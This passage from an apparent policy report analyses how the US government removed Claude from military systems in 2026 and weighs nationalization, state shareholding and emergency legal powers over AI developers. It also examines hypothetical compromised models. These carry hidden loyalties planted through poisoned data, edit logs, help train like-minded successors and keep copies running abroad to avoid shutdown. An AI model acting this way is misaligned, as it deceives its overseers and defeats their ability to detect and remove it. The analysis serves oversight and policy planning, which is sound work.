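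### Why replacement took months

A source close to Palantir said it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones", according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. The Pentagon's difficulty was that Claude was the only model on its classified networks. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that he had "many other vendors" to choose from, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, but none of them yet had a model in use on those networks.

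Contractors had also built on Claude. Reuters reported on March 19, in a story carried by the radio station WDEZ, that Maven used many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Military developers also stood to lose agents they had created to search large amounts of data.

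A replacement then needed security approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon moved Maven in less than half that time. Saunders may have been too pessimistic, or approval may go faster when only the model changes and the software around it stays. Officials may also have shortened the checks, which would help the military remove a suspect model sooner but leave it knowing less about the new one.

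The war made any interruption more damaging. Davies could exempt "mission-critical activities" from her deadline if no alternative existed, and Reuters reported in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) that such use might continue beyond six months. One official said staff had gone back to doing some searches by hand in Microsoft Excel.

Many of the people involved also did not want to stop using Claude. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building things with it. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle. Claude did nothing to cause this resistance except be useful. People acting in good faith would defend a compromised model in the same way if it did its ordinary work well.

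### The exception for Mythos

While the Pentagon was removing Claude and arguing in court that Anthropic's products endangered national security, one of its agencies was adopting a newer Anthropic model. By April 19 the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most powerful model, according to two sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The White House was also discussing wider use of Mythos. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that even officials who disliked the company conceded that its tools could help the country's security, or harm it in the wrong hands.

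The president's June memorandum on AI and national security, NSPM-11, included a waiver that could cover Mythos, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026). The government was still divided in September. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic", and the next day Michael posted that the company was still a supply chain risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

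The military depended on Claude because it had spent more than a year building its work around the model. The NSA can't have wanted Mythos for that reason, because Mythos was new. It wanted the model's capabilities, apparently in cybersecurity. A government can therefore end one kind of dependence on a company and begin another within two months. This pattern would be bad if the company were compromised, because officials would make exceptions for its most capable model and use it where a disloyal model could do the most damage.

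Two things reduce the danger. The NSA is better equipped than most agencies to monitor what a hacking model does. A developer's technical lead may also be brief. Michael said that the leading developer changes every month and "maybe every week", and an agency that can wait for a competitor to catch up needs a waiver less.

### If officials had suspected a hidden fault

The Pentagon's timetable shows how long it takes to replace a model without interrupting work. Switching one off is much faster. Hegseth chose to keep Anthropic's services for up to six months to allow what he called "a seamless transition". He could have cut Claude off the same day if he had believed it was slanting target lists. Anthropic could not have kept it running, because Claude Gov ran on computers the company did not control.

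Whether officials would do that on a mere suspicion depends on what they would lose. Let *C* be the cost of doing without the model for a while, *H* the harm from keeping it if it is compromised, and *p* the probability that it is. If removal would prevent all of the harm, switching it off is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *C*, which means *p* > *C*/*H*.

Suppose that in peacetime *C* is a tenth of *H*. Officials should then remove the model if they think there is more than a 10 percent chance of a fault. If a war raises *C* to half of *H*, they should wait until the chance is above 50 percent. About 32 percent of alarms were correct in the earlier example of a probe that tests models for hidden goals. One such alarm would be enough to remove the model in peacetime, but not during the war. Officials who depend on a compromised model can therefore leave it in place even when they have noticed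 something wrong and are weighing the evidence sensibly.

Once officials decided to remove a model, they would have to find every copy of it and every product that relied on it. The 2026 removal of Claude suggests that this would be slow. The Air Force laboratory gave its contractors more than three weeks just to report where they used Anthropic's products, and Breaking Defense explained that a company may not know, because software firms often build on one another's services. The supplier could help by listing its customers and partners, but a compromised supplier might leave some out or have its own model compile the list.

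Code written by Claude is even harder to trace. According to Wiley Connect, the government's lawyers said in court that the designation did not stop contractors from using Claude under a general license to write software for military systems. The Pentagon could forbid this separately. Allowing such use makes some sense in a dispute over what Claude may be used for, but it would be dangerous if the model were disloyal, because flaws in its code would remain after the model was removed.

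Officials would also have to check the model's past work. A source told CBS News that Claude's main task for the military was sifting intelligence reports, finding patterns and summarizing them. In the same report, Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, estimated that American forces were processing about a thousand potential targets a day, or 28,000 in four weeks. If an analyst needed 15 minutes to check each target against the raw reports, the review would take 7,000 hours. That would occupy 44 people full time for another four weeks, more than twice the 20 or so people in a targeting cell the Army had run with Maven.

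Summaries are probably a bigger problem than target files, because analysts quote them in later reports and file those reports in databases. The replacement model then uses those reports as evidence, so it could repeat the old model's slant even if it is sound itself.

An order to remove every trace of a supplier's products could make it impossible to investigate a model's suspicious answers, because investigators need the weights, inputs and logs to reproduce them. The Pentagon was not planning such an investigation in 2026, so it had little reason to keep this material. If it suspects a model in the future, it should keep a sealed copy on a separate machine before deleting the rest.

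A compromised developer could also go to court, and its staff might sincerely believe that their product was sound. Anthropic's suit got it back onto the civilian government's list in five weeks. A civilian agency that removed a model because of a probe's alarm or secret intelligence might therefore have to take it back before the agency could prove its case. The military would probably have more time, at least during a war, since the D.C. Circuit refused in April to pause the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic.

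Changing models carries a temporary risk. Every model has its own typical mistakes, as Scientific American pointed out, and users learn where to look for them. After a change, they may keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies automation bias, told the magazine she worried about "a slightly heightened risk" of it in the early stages. If the new model were compromised, its harmful actions would be harder to catch during those first months.

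### The case for several suppliers

The government has responded by seeking to buy from several developers. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum, the White House blamed the Biden administration's policy for "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until October 3, to change their purchasing so they could quickly bring in models from multiple vendors.

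This should make withdrawal much easier. If an approved substitute is already running, *C* falls and officials can act on weaker evidence. The State Department's experience supports this, though that case involved a chatbot and not a war. Michael argued for this arrangement because a single supplier might fall behind its competitors, but it also helps if a supplier turns out to be disloyal.

It does less to keep compromised models out. Suppose that each developer has a 5 percent chance of being compromised, independently of the others. A military that gives all its work to one of them has a 5 percent chance that all of the work is affected. If it divides the work equally among three, the chance that at least one is compromised is

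1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14,

while the chance that all three are is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. The average share of the work that a compromised developer handles is 5 percent either way. The military has exchanged a small risk of losing everything for a larger risk of losing a third.

That exchange is good if an AI would need most of the armed forces to seize power, but bad if a single distorted decision would cause the damage, or if Tom Davidson is right that a tenth of military AI could be enough for a coup when the rest doesn't intervene.

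The figure of 1 in 8,000 also assumes that each developer's risk of compromise is independent of the others'. They train their models on much of the same public text, and some of them buy data from the same companies. An attacker who planted documents on the open web might affect several models at once. If half of each developer's 5 percent risk came from a cause that affected all three, the chance that all three were compromised would be about 1 in 40.

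The government's demands may add to this problem. NSPM-11 lets agencies end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy aims, which gives every supplier a reason to meet the same demands. If the Pentagon wants models that seldom refuse and each company trains its model to do so, the models could develop similar side effects. Each extra supplier's model also needs testing, so a fixed number of testers will have less time for each one.

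### One platform under several models

The models may also share the software that connects them to the military's data. Palantir's platform provided Claude in Maven and now provides Claude's replacements. StateChat also uses Palantir. In September, a Defense One headline described Maven as "becoming the Pentagon's everything app".

The Pentagon could replace Claude as fast as it did partly because it used a common platform. Palantir could install another model without moving 179 data sources or teaching officers to use a new interface. But the platform also determines which documents a model receives and how its answer appears to the user. If the platform leaves out the reports about a certain port, models from three different companies will all omit the port, so comparing their answers won't reveal the gap and might even reassure the officer.

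The fault may not have started at Palantir. Some of Maven's workflows came from Claude Code, and unless Palantir rebuilt all of them, the new models are running inside software that Claude helped write. To become independent, the Pentagon would need someone other than Palantir to send a sample of raw reports directly to a second model. It would also need a way to replace Maven, which would be much harder than replacing Claude. Palantir's Maven-related contracts with the Pentagon and other security agencies could be worth more than $1 billion, and the officers who changed models in 2026 kept using Maven.

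## Nationalization and joint government AI projects

The Pentagon could drop Claude in 2026 because Anthropic was a separate company with competitors. If the government had merged all the American frontier developers into one project, it would have had no other American frontier model to switch to. Officials looking for a fault in its model would have worked for the same organization as the people who had missed it, though they would also have had much better access to the evidence.

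### Four forms of state control

Besides nationalizing a company or joining it in a project, the state can buy shares, which makes it a part-owner with whatever votes the shares carry. It can also control a company through regulation and contracts without owning any of it.

A government can have strong control over a company without owning any of it. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that the US government typically has no stake in companies like Lockheed Martin and Boeing. But it is the main buyer of their weapons, decides which employees may see classified information, puts its own inspectors in their plants, and can make them fill its orders first. A government that held 5 percent of an AI company's shares but had none of these powers would have much less control over it.

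| Form | Who owns the developer | Who directs the work | Nearest American example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full nationalization | The state | Officials | None among frontier developers |
| Joint project | Usually private shareholders | Officials and executives together | The Genesis Mission, loosely |
| State shareholding | The state and private shareholders | Executives and the board | Intel |
| Regulation and contract | Private shareholders | Executives, within the state's rules | Lockheed Martin |

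A government can also get most of the effect of nationalization while leaving AI companies under their shareholders' ownership. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the president might be able to reserve so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The companies would then have little choice about joining.

### Proposals for a new Manhattan Project

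The Manhattan Project was the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs. Since 2024 it has been the usual comparison for a government effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government AGI project in June 2024, in *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. His case was mainly a prediction that the US government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought it need not be literal nationalization and expected something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the cloud companies and the AI developers, which would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his). He also expected Congress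 to spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner argues that no private company can withstand a full Chinese effort to steal its weights, and that only the state can supply the necessary vetting, monitoring and physical protection. He also argues that superintelligence would be a weapon, and that democracies put their most powerful weapons under elected governments. Leaving it in private hands, in his view, would let a chief executive hold enough power to stage a coup. He says courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained governments, whereas AI companies' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He probably meant November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within days.

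The argument about command holds if the AI obeys its commanders. It is weaker if the AI is compromised, because a proper chain of command would then end in an AI that secretly serves someone else. The argument also relies on people who can refuse orders, and a project that automates their jobs would remove those people.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress establish and fund a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The program would include multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, making it a joint project rather than a nationalization. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites the recommendation as part of a growing call for government involvement, and asserts that every American frontier developer is "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese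 Communist Party.

If that assertion is right, it supports stronger security, but it should also make officials wary of a merger. An intruder who can copy a company's weights may also be able to insert poisoned data, and a merger would then bring the effects of that tampering into the government's most sensitive program.

No such project exists in December 2026. The government buys from several competing developers, though Aschenbrenner's prediction has until 2028 to come true.

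### What the Genesis Mission does

The nearest thing to a joint project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump set up by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy runs it. The department's national laboratories do basic science, and some of them design nuclear weapons. According to the department's page *Artificial Intelligence*, the mission combines the laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI in one system to speed up research.

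The Genesis Mission has mostly funded research so far. In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose nearly 300 projects in energy, basic science and national security (*Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects*, 2026). Several other agencies were contributing, according to Washenko's *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (2026). In October the department announced another 18 awards for what it calls "Super Intelligence (SI) for science" and counted 297 projects in the first year (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

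Aschenbrenner expected Congress to spend trillions of dollars, and five billion is half of one percent of a single trillion. Nothing in these announcements merges the frontier developers or gives the state their model weights. The mission also has ordinary bureaucratic troubles. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that its head, Darío Gil, rejected reports that his office was diverting other research money to the mission.

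The Genesis Mission gives AI developers another way into the state. In October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and others committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the mission's consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Anthropic also asked the D.C. Circuit that month to reconsider the company's exclusion from the Pentagon, which shows that a developer shut out by one department can still supply tools to another.

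The mission could also become a useful check on the developers. Several rival developers take part in it, and the laboratories have their own large computers and scientists with security clearances. If the developers agreed to share weights, the laboratories could examine models without relying on the developers' computers. Nothing public indicates that this is part of the plan.

### Buying into the companies

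In June 2026 President Trump confirmed that his administration was discussing a public stake in the big AI companies. Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, quoted him describing concepts in which "pieces could be given to the American public". White House officials had reportedly discussed the idea with OpenAI's Sam Altman for more than a year. Under the proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that might pay dividends to households. The administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, wrote that no legal mechanism existed for the AI plan.

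By July the stake under discussion was 5 percent, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). It would be worth $42.5 billion at the $850 billion valuation Stan used. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* that Altman's idea was for all the leading AI companies to give up the same share. No agreement appears to have followed.

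Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public stake ten times as large. On June 18 he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which would impose a one-time tax, paid in newly issued stock. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to a public fund, leaving its existing shareholders with half. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI, including those that build data centers, make AI chips, or develop models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Companies with other large businesses would have to separate their AI business first.

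A seven-member commission would vote the shares and appoint representatives to the companies' boards. With exactly half the votes, it could block any decision that needed a majority but could not pass one alone. Its representatives could put public safety ahead of profit without being liable to other shareholders. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter.

Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Adam Thierer opposed government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that every major technological revolution brings calls for political control or public ownership, always in the name of goals such as safety, security and jobs.

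None of the shareholding plans was designed to find hidden faults, and a 5 percent stake would hardly help find them. Directors under Sanders's plan could do more, since a director can normally demand information that an ordinary shareholder cannot. They could ask for an audit of the training data and challenge executives who refused.

A public stake would also give the government a reason not to investigate whether a developer's AI is compromised. Sanders's office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 percent annual dividend could pay every American more than $1,000. Suppose one developer makes up a fifth of the fund, and its shares lose half their value when officials announce that its AI is compromised. The fund would lose $700 billion, and each person's payment would fall by about $100 a year. Officials might still make the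 announcement, but they would want to be very sure first.

The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* also objects that the commission's representatives would sit on the boards of all the competing companies with the same legal goals and would tend to vote alike, even though the bill forbids the commission to coordinate those companies. If the representatives pushed every developer toward the same training methods or safety-testing contractor, the companies would be more likely to overlook the same problems.

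### One Western project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider what would happen if all Western AGI development became a single project. They say it is very unclear whether this would be good overall, but their best guess is that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power.

The usual argument for a single project is that companies racing one another neglect safety. A single project would have no Western competitor and could more easily stop to fix a problem. Hadshar and Davidson accept this but expect the benefit to be modest. Teams inside the project might still compete, regulation could also restrain separate companies, and rivals sometimes make one another safer by examining each other's systems and trying to look more responsible.

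The effect on the race with China is uncertain. Pooling Western computing power might give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to pause development. But China might pool its own resources in response, or blockade Taiwan to slow the Americans down. And a government that had set up the project to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.

A single project would have fewer systems to defend against theft and would probably get the government's best protection. It would also be a more valuable target, so spies would try harder and start earlier. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger might do more to keep model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have more reason to try. They see no reason in principle why the government could not protect several companies, although they say they are not security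 experts.

Even very good security has trouble stopping insiders, and a misaligned AI would be an insider from the start. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed atomic bomb designs to the Soviet Union while working on the Manhattan Project, and confessed only in 1950.

Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentration of power. A single project would have the only frontier AI in the West, would face less pressure to sell it widely, and would be closer to the government. They think it would probably be easier to plant a secret loyalty in such a project undetected, because fewer independent people would have the skill to expose it. The project could have rules to limit its power, such as a ban on political lobbying or a requirement to let companies adapt and sell its models. But a government can repeal these rules, and Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that would stop a very powerful project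 from ignoring them.

Aschenbrenner's essay, published six months earlier, contains the main reply. He argues that competing companies are a strange protection against abuse of superintelligence, since nobody keeps the government's nuclear weapons in check by giving private companies their own. The comparison is fair for the use of a weapon but less so for finding faults, because a rival's engineers can test a model and publish what they find without having a weapon.

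People who worry more about misalignment might also draw a different conclusion from the same analysis. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of a misalignment catastrophe below 10 percent, which they note is lower than many estimates. Someone who thinks it is 50 percent would value a pause much more highly and might accept the concentration of power to get one. But if the misalignment were hidden, the people running the project would not know they needed to pause.

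Writers also disagree about whether a government AI project is inevitable. Aschenbrenner says it is. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* replies that modern armies depend completely on electricity, steel and computing, yet the government is still only a customer for all three. The comparison has a weakness, because a foreign spy could steal an AI model by copying its files, which is not possible with a power grid. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects instead that describing AI as a national contest helps bring about the dangerous world he predicts.

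Hadshar and Davidson do not think rising costs will force AI developers to merge. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both cover their costs. They also expect the government to have other ways to get involved, such as defense contracts, and later events support this. The Pentagon put several companies' models on its classified networks without merging the companies.

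Two of their compromises differ in how far a hidden fault could spread. In one, a central project does the initial training and safety tests, then shares models with companies that adapt and sell them. Every product in the country would then be built from the same weights and might carry a loyalty planted during the initial training. In the other, companies keep training their own models but need a central body's approval for a much more capable one. The models would remain independent, so a fault in one would be less likely to reach them all.

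### Bostrom's case for private companies

Bostrom would leave AGI to one or more private companies, under government rules, and encourage people and governments worldwide to buy shares. He thinks existing property and company law may be more reliable than a new institution first tested during the most dangerous period of AI development. The company and the government would each have considerable power, which he calls "a kind of dual veto". He contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, which was so secret that Harry Truman learned of it only after succeeding Roosevelt as president.

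Bostrom also argues that private ownership could be fairer to the world. A project that belonged equally to all Americans would exclude the 95.8 percent of people who live elsewhere. Its ownership would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.96, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 is total inequality. He estimates that global stock ownership has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, which is still very unequal but slightly less so.

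Under Bostrom's model, the government could forbid a product, stop the development of more advanced AI models, and insist on vetting technical staff. Because regulation may be too slow for AI, he suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, or officials who work inside the company. At the most interventionist end, he allows for a public-private partnership or "soft nationalization".

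Officials inside the company might well find a fault, and the AI would still need a contract to get into the state. But Bostrom also wants to reassure investors that the government will not seize the company, and some of his methods would protect a compromised AI. He suggests keeping data centers and weights in several countries, so that no single government can take everything. If Washington then ordered a shutdown because the AI was dangerous, copies could keep running abroad, in the kind of place that Holden Karnofsky's rebellious AIs would look for.

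Bostrom also proposes giving foreign governments cryptographic keys and having the data centers run only while enough of those governments keep sending signed messages. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six could stop the machines by withholding theirs. He proposes this to deter the United States from seizing the company, but it would also give other governments a way to stop an AI that had gained influence in Washington. Persuading six governments would take time, though, and the AI might have supporters in some of them.

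A joint project can also involve several states. Bostrom discusses a "CERN for AGI", named after the European physics laboratory, and doubts that it could keep secrets with staff from all over the world. Aschenbrenner wants Britain, Japan, South Korea and other allies in the American project. More governments would have the right to ask questions, but an unnoticed fault could spread to all their armed forces.

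### What a state could learn by owning the developer

The best argument for nationalization as a way to find hidden faults is that it could give government testers more access. In Anthropic's auditing game, only the teams with the model's weights and training data found its hidden aim. A government that owned the developer could let its testers use both. They could also run probes on unreleased models, read the records of the company's internal agents, and question its engineers without negotiating with its lawyers.

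Merging the developers would remove some of this advantage. Suppose, for illustration, that testers with full access find a hidden loyalty half of the time and testers with only prompts find it a tenth of the time. Suppose also that each of two rival developers has a 20 percent chance of noticing it, and that all these chances are independent. The probabilities that everyone misses it are then:

- 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.58 if the government has only prompts and the rivals survive;
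- 0.5 if the government takes over all the developers and merges them;
- 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 if the government has full access and the rivals survive.

The merger is a little better than buying the model as an ordinary customer. Full access without a merger is much better than either.

The merged project might do better than this if it hired the rivals' best investigators. But they would need the freedom to embarrass their new employer, and they would no longer have a competitor's commercial reason to do so.

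### What a compromised AI could gain from the takeover

When the Pentagon bought Claude Gov, it received particular models through other companies. A government that takes over a developer also gets its unreleased models, the code that trains their successors, and agents that already have accounts and permissions on the company's systems. Those agents become government agents on the day of the takeover, without any official having to decide whether each one is fit for government work. That decision is the second of the five steps and a natural point at which to stop a bad model.

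Nationalization would also remove the separation between supplier and customer. Anthropic could not access Claude Gov after delivery, and the Pentagon decided when to install a new version. In a government laboratory, the people who train, test and use a model might all answer to one director and share one network. The state could restore the separation within the project by creating a testing agency with its own computers, but someone would have to insist on this despite pressure from everyone else to deliver the new model.

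The officials in charge of a government project would also have different incentives. When a Pentagon tester finds a fault in a supplier's model, the mistake is the supplier's, but a fault in the government's own model embarrasses the tester's superiors, who may have promised the president that the AI was safe.

Secrecy would make the problem easier to hide. Internet users found Grok's faults within hours, which they could not do with a model that runs only on classified machines. Much of the public evidence about Claude Gov came out because Anthropic sued the government, and a state laboratory would not sue its own department. Even senior officials can be kept uninformed, as Truman was about the Manhattan Project when he was vice president. Aschenbrenner does want Congress involved and the AI project's key officials confirmed by the Senate.

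Merging AI developers might raise the chance that the state's main AI is compromised. If a government divides its work equally among three independent developers and one is compromised, only a third of the work is at risk. If it merged them and pooled their data, code and agents, one bad source might be enough to corrupt the joint model and put all of the work at risk. The government could avoid this by building on one developer's systems and discarding the rest, but it would have to choose a developer whose systems weren't compromised.

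Removing the AI after a merger would be harder than removing Claude was. The Pentagon could move its work to OpenAI, Google and xAI, but a government that had merged the developers would have no equally capable substitute. It would have to go without its best AI until it had trained another, perhaps with help from the agents it wanted to remove.

### Taking over before the fault and after it

The order of events affects what the state gets from a takeover. Suppose a developer's AI becomes compromised in month 12, and the government needs 18 months after a takeover to build an inspection team independent of the developer. (The Pentagon took that long to vet Anthropic for top secret work.) Suppose also that officials connect the AI to state systems on the day of the takeover.

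| | Takeover in month 0 | Takeover in month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection team ready | Month 18 | Month 42 |
| Time the compromised AI spends in the company before the takeover | None | 12 months |
| Time it spends inside the state before the team is ready | 6 months | 18 months |
| Earlier models for comparison | Sound ones, in the state's hands | Whatever the company kept and the AI did not alter |

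In the early takeover, officials have a year with a sound AI. They can get to know the staff, seal copies of the models and training data, and keep records on machines that the company's agents cannot reach. The inspectors are not ready when something goes wrong in month 12, but six months later they can compare the suspect model with a sealed copy from before the change. If an intruder planted the fault, the sealed training data will help show when.

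An early takeover carries its own danger because the loyalty is planted in the AI from inside the state. The government never has to decide whether to buy the AI, and there may be no rival left to notice that it has changed. If the person who plants the loyalty runs the project, he may also control the inspectors.

In the late takeover, the AI has had a year to prepare. It may have edited logs or helped train a successor that shares its goals, in which case comparing the two models would show little difference. The officials who arrive in month 24 do not know the company's systems and will want a quick explanation, which is easiest to get from the company's AI. The AI could then write the inventory of models, summarize the safety records and help move everything to classified computers. The state would have given it a role in official decisions before anyone had checked it.

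After a late takeover, the government can also do what a customer never can: stop all the company's machines at once, copy everything to sealed storage, and bring in outsiders to examine it with another developer's model. If it keeps the AI off state systems until the inspectors are ready, the 18 months inside the state fall to zero, but the government must go 18 months without the AI it has just acquired. A government that nationalized the company to win a race with China would probably not accept that delay.

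The late order also seems more likely. Aschenbrenner expects the government to act after a frightening demonstration of AI's abilities or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the developers. Officials who take over a company because spies have been inside it would have a specific reason to fear tampering, but very little time to check for it. Aschenbrenner expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted", and argues that if the project is coming anyway, it should start a couple of years early. Hadshar and Davidson agree that the project should start early if it is inevitable, but they doubt that it is.

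The example is a reason to start early, but it does not show that the state must own anything. The state could begin the same 18 months of preparation in month 0 by placing inspectors inside private companies, as it already does with its weapons manufacturers. The team would be ready in month 18, with sealed copies of the earlier models, and the developers' agents would still be outside the government.

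## State powers to inspect, seize or shut down a developer

If an inspector finds a fault in an AI, someone still needs the power to act on it. Congress has passed no law for stopping an AI developer. Presidents have older powers, most of them from the world wars and the Cold War, to put military orders ahead of civilian ones, freeze foreign property or take over a plant. None of them fits an AI with a hidden fault very well. Yet in June 2026 the Trump administration needed only days to make Anthropic take two new models offline.

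### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, and has repeatedly renewed it, sometimes after a lapse. The act's best-known power lets the president require a company to accept a contract that promotes the national defense and to fill it before other customers' contracts. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, which might include the computing power in a data center. Anyone who willfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

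Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act on Anthropic in February 2026, and his demand could have meant two things. He might have wanted the existing Claude Gov without the two limits in the contract, which would have taken little engineering because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Or he might have wanted a newly trained model that refused less. The Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term of sale and that it did not supply the retrained model. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk instead, so no court had to rule on those arguments.

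The government's power to compel a company to fill its orders is nearly useless against a compromised developer, because it makes the company deliver more. Using that power in February would have moved Claude further into the military.

A lesser-known section of the act would help more. It lets the president subpoena a company's records, inspect its premises and take sworn testimony when needed to carry out the act. In 2023 President Biden used the act to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the power to demand information comes from the act itself. A president who suspected tampering could still try to use it to get a developer's training records.

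### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency freeze property and block transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The threat must come wholly or largely from outside the United States, so the act would fit a case where a foreign intelligence service had planted a loyalty in a model, but it fits poorly if an American company's AI acquired its own goals by accident during training.

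The act also exempts "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok partly because of that exemption, and a developer could argue that it also covers a model's answers. The Supreme Court held in February 2026 that the act does not authorize tariffs, so judges could be skeptical if a president stretched it to cover a domestic AI fault.

The Communications Act of 1934 allows a president who proclaims a state or threat of war to close or take control of facilities for wire communication. Whether a data center counts as one is an open question.

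### Seizing a plant

The United States has seized private companies before, usually to keep them operating. During the Second World War, Congress let the president take over plants where labor disputes threatened production. In April 1944, soldiers carried Sewell Avery, the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of his Chicago office after he defied the government in a dispute with a union. Officials took over more of the company's stores that December. A federal judge then ruled that the law covered production and did not apply to a retailer, but an appeals court reversed the ruling in June 1945. Seizing an AI developer could lead to a similar dispute over whether a data center counts as a plant.

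That wartime law has expired, but a section of the 1948 draft law remains in force. If a company refuses to fill a government order for articles or materials that the armed forces need, the president can take immediate possession of its plant and operate it, paying fair compensation. Lawyers could dispute whether a model's weights are an "article". The law lets the president run the plant to produce what the government ordered, not shut it down.

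In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled against a president who had seized property without such a law. On April 8, hours before a planned steelworkers' strike and while American troops were fighting in Korea, President Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, his secretary of commerce, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer appointed the companies' own presidents to keep running them for the government. Truman reported to Congress the next morning, and Congress did nothing. The companies sued and won on June 2, by six votes to three.

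Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that it came from neither. Two statutes allowed some seizures, but the government admitted it had not met their conditions. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents a general power to seize plants in labor disputes and had decided against it.

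Judges now rely more on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three groups. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when Congress has ruled it out. When Congress has said nothing, the president acts in a "zone of twilight" where much depends on events. A sudden seizure of an AI developer would probably fall into this middle group today, and the president's lawyers would cite the emergency.

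The steel companies got their mills back after 55 days. A court could also return a data center, but officials might have copied the weights by then, and nobody could be sure that every copy had been deleted. As in 1952, a seizure might also change less than it seemed to. Officials would need the developer's engineers, who would keep using the company's AI to run its systems.

### Early access, and what happened in June 2026

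On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), under which developers can let the government examine their most capable models early. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, officials get up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reported that the White House had invited AI executives to a signing in late May and then abruptly postponed it.

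Participation is voluntary. *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, by the law firm Alston & Bird, stresses that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licenses, preclearance or permits.

Developers soon had reason to doubt that they could refuse. About ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that the company had unveiled only days earlier. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that the directive barred foreign nationals from using the models and that Anthropic took both offline to comply. The company presumably could not separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough. The directive resembles an export control, since American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export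 even when it happens within the United States.

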